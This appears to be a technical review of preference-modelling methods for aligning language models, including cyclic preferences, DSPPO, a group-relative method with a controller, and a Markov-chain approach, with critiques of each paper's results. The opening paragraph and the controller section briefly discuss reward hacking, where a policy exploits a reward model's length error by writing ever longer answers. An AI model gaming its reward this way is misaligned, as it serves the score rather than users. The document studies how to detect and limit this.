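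The 8B General Preference Model scored higher than its Bradley–Terry counterpart on RewardBench, but its better predictions of judges' choices did not lead to a better policy once length was taken into account. A small error in how a reward model scores length may hardly affect its results on a benchmark of fixed answers, but a policy can exploit that error by writing longer and longer answers.

### Training on the ranking first

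*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses the two parts of its HRC model, the ranking and the cycle, to change the game from round to round. The method is called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, or DSPPO. In round t, the score for a pair is

(1 + λ/√t) × (ranking part) + (1 − λ/√t) × (cyclic part).

Here λ is a setting the developer chooses, unrelated to the penalty on the policy. The researchers prove that the average policy still approaches the solution of the unmodified game as the number of rounds grows, because the extra weight on the ranking fades.

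But they trained for only three rounds. With their preferred λ = 1, the ranking part has a weight of 2 in the first round and the cyclic part 0. The weights are 1.71 and 0.29 in the second round, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. The method's best results therefore come from training that starts with a purely scalar reward and keeps the cyclic part's weight below a third of the ranking part's.

With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, HRC with DSPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points higher than HRC with ordinary SPPO. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so the figure isn't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, HRC with DSPPO won 46.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model with SPPO and 40.9% for Bradley–Terry rewards with SPPO.

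The paper also reports what happens with other values of λ, using an 8B reward model:

| λ | Weights in round one (ranking, cyclic) | Length-controlled win rate after round three |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 2 | 38.66% |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 40.62% |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 40.85% |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 41.90% |
| 2 | 3, −1 | 40.15% |

Starting on the cyclic part alone gave a worse result than starting on the ranking alone, but the difference between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is only 1.28 points. If each of the 805 prompts is a win or loss, the sampling error of one win rate is about 1.7 points. Using the same prompts for every policy reduces the error in the difference, but the researchers picked the best of nine values of λ on the same benchmark.

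A final experiment trained a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, which reached 52.20% with HRC and DSPPO and 48.79% with Bradley–Terry rewards and SPPO. This comparison changes both the reward model and the training method, so it can't show how much each contributed. Raising the weight of the ranking in early rounds might also help a Bradley–Terry model, which represents only a ranking.

### Comparing answers within a group

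*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely. With a scalar reward, the group's average serves only as a baseline, but a General Preference Model scores each answer by comparing it with the others in the group.

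The method samples eight answers, and a preference model represents each with six numbers, two for each of its three planes. In each plane, the method calculates every answer's average score against the other seven, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Finally, it adds the three results for each answer, weighting each plane by the prompt-dependent λ from the preference model.

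Dividing each plane's scores by their spread stops one quality, such as length, from dominating the total merely because its scores have a wider range. But after the division, a plane in which eight answers barely differ has the same spread as one in which they differ greatly. This changes the underlying game, because the total is no longer an answer's average log-odds against the group. An answer that the preference model strongly favours may therefore not get the highest total.

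To catch reward hacking as it happens, a separate controller tracks each plane's share of the variation in scores. If the shares move too far from their values at the start of training, the controller lowers the weight of the planes whose shares have grown, raises the weight of the others and strengthens the penalty on the policy.

The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 are much larger than those of the earlier methods. All of these policies started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 8B reward models:

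| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley–Terry rewards | 41.92% |
| New method, one plane | 44.21% |
| New method, three planes, no controller | 52.84% |
| New method, three planes, one division for all planes | about 52.5% |
| New method, three planes, complete | 56.51% |

The complete method's answers were also 15% shorter than those of GRPO with Bradley–Terry rewards, so length can't explain the gain.

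It is less clear that cycles explain the improvement. A preference model with one plane can already represent the ice cycle, but it did only 2.3 points better than Bradley–Terry rewards. The extra planes added another 12.3 points. They let the model represent a cycle together with an answer that beats it, which one plane can't do, but they also let the plane-by-plane division and the controller work. A useful control would be to divide several ordinary scalar rewards by their own standard deviations and add them up. If this did as well, the benefit would come from keeping several qualities apart, not from representing cycles.

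The paper also includes a proposition that its method rejects answers that improve one quality at the expense of the others. The proposition assumes that the weighted losses on the other qualities exceed the weighted gain, which just restates the conclusion. It would also hold for a scalar reward that summed the same weighted qualities.

The comparison with GRPO probably overstates the new method's advantage too. The researchers compared the methods at the third epoch (pass through the training prompts), when the Bradley–Terry version was already past its peak, so stopping it earlier would have narrowed the gap. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, the new method won 1.3% of the time and GRPO 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one starting policy with one set of training preferences, and that their judge was another language model.

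The most useful evidence for the controller comes from longer training. The policy trained without it was 3.67 points worse than the one trained with it after three epochs, and 8.65 points worse after five. An overly sensitive controller did worse than no controller, because it corrected changes that were improvements.

### Moving from one answer to the next

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares the policy for its worst possible opponent, while a chatbot's user isn't trying to beat the chatbot. They think improving an answer is more like taking turns, in which someone reads the current answer and writes one that people would prefer.

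Their method does this by chance. Starting from an answer x, it draws the next answer y with probability proportional to

(probability of y under the starting policy) × e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) says how strongly judges prefer y to x. We can use the log-odds. If the starting policy writes each ice answer equally often and the current answer is A, the next is C 57% of the time, A 29% and B 14%. Repeating the step many times gives a sequence called a Markov chain, and the share of time it spends on each answer settles down. These shares are the new policy.

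By symmetry, the chain spends a third of its time on each ice answer. If the starting policy is uneven, the methods give different results:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Trained on equal Bradley–Terry rewards | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Markov chain | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Nash learning with log-odds and a penalty of 1 | 51% | 25% | 24% |

Both methods that use the cycle move some probability to C, because C beats A, the most common starting answer. Neither reaches an equal mixture, because both stay close to the starting policy.

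Koriyama and Liang prove that the two methods and scalar training agree exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. When the cyclic part is weak, the two methods still agree with each other to a first approximation. Their first step is then nearly the same as training on a scalar reward equal to an answer's average margin against the starting policy. The cyclic part enters at the second step and, to the same approximation, later steps add nothing further. If naturally occurring cycles are weak, a developer could therefore get most of the benefit from two rounds of training.

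They also prove that the chain approaches its final shares faster when the cyclic part is weaker. In the ice example, the gap is guaranteed to shrink by at least 31% per step on average. These theorems apply to policies that follow the rule exactly, so they don't show whether a trained language model would give better answers.

### Reasons to keep a scalar reward

A scalar reward takes much less compute than a pair preference model, though the General Preference Model removes most of the difference. A developer can also store a scalar reward and reuse it in any later round, but has to recalculate an average margin whenever the opponent changes.

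A fixed reward also makes progress easier to measure. In self-play, a developer might check that each new policy beats the previous one. With cyclic preferences, training could replace a policy that always writes A with one that always writes C, then one that always writes B, then the original. Each replacement would win two times in three, but after three rounds nothing would have improved. Comparing every policy with one fixed opponent avoids this problem, but gives a scalar score relative to that opponent.

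Training with scalar rewards can also be unstable. GRPO with Bradley–Terry rewards got worse as training continued, and the controller that prevented this in the newer method works only when there are several planes to monitor. But a developer can instead limit reward hacking with a stronger penalty or by stopping early, neither of which requires a model of cycles.

The strongest reason to keep a scalar reward is that a cycle may not be worth following. If the labels form a cycle because judges guessed or missed an error, the game treats their mistakes as a preference. If different users want different things, finding out what each one wants is better than giving each a random answer. Liu and colleagues themselves assume that every individual has a consistent ranking, and suggest that a model could not be aligned with someone whose own preferences were cyclic.

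A mixture makes more sense when the prompt asks for an opinion. If users disagree about the best season, a chatbot that always says "autumn" could push many people towards one view. Liu and colleagues worry most about this kind of prompt.

The ice question is a request for an explanation, however, and under the game's solution the model tells a third of users that ice floats because of trapped air. A developer could rule out wrong explanations before the game starts. With C ruled out, judges prefer A to B two times in three, so the solution is for the model to write A every time.
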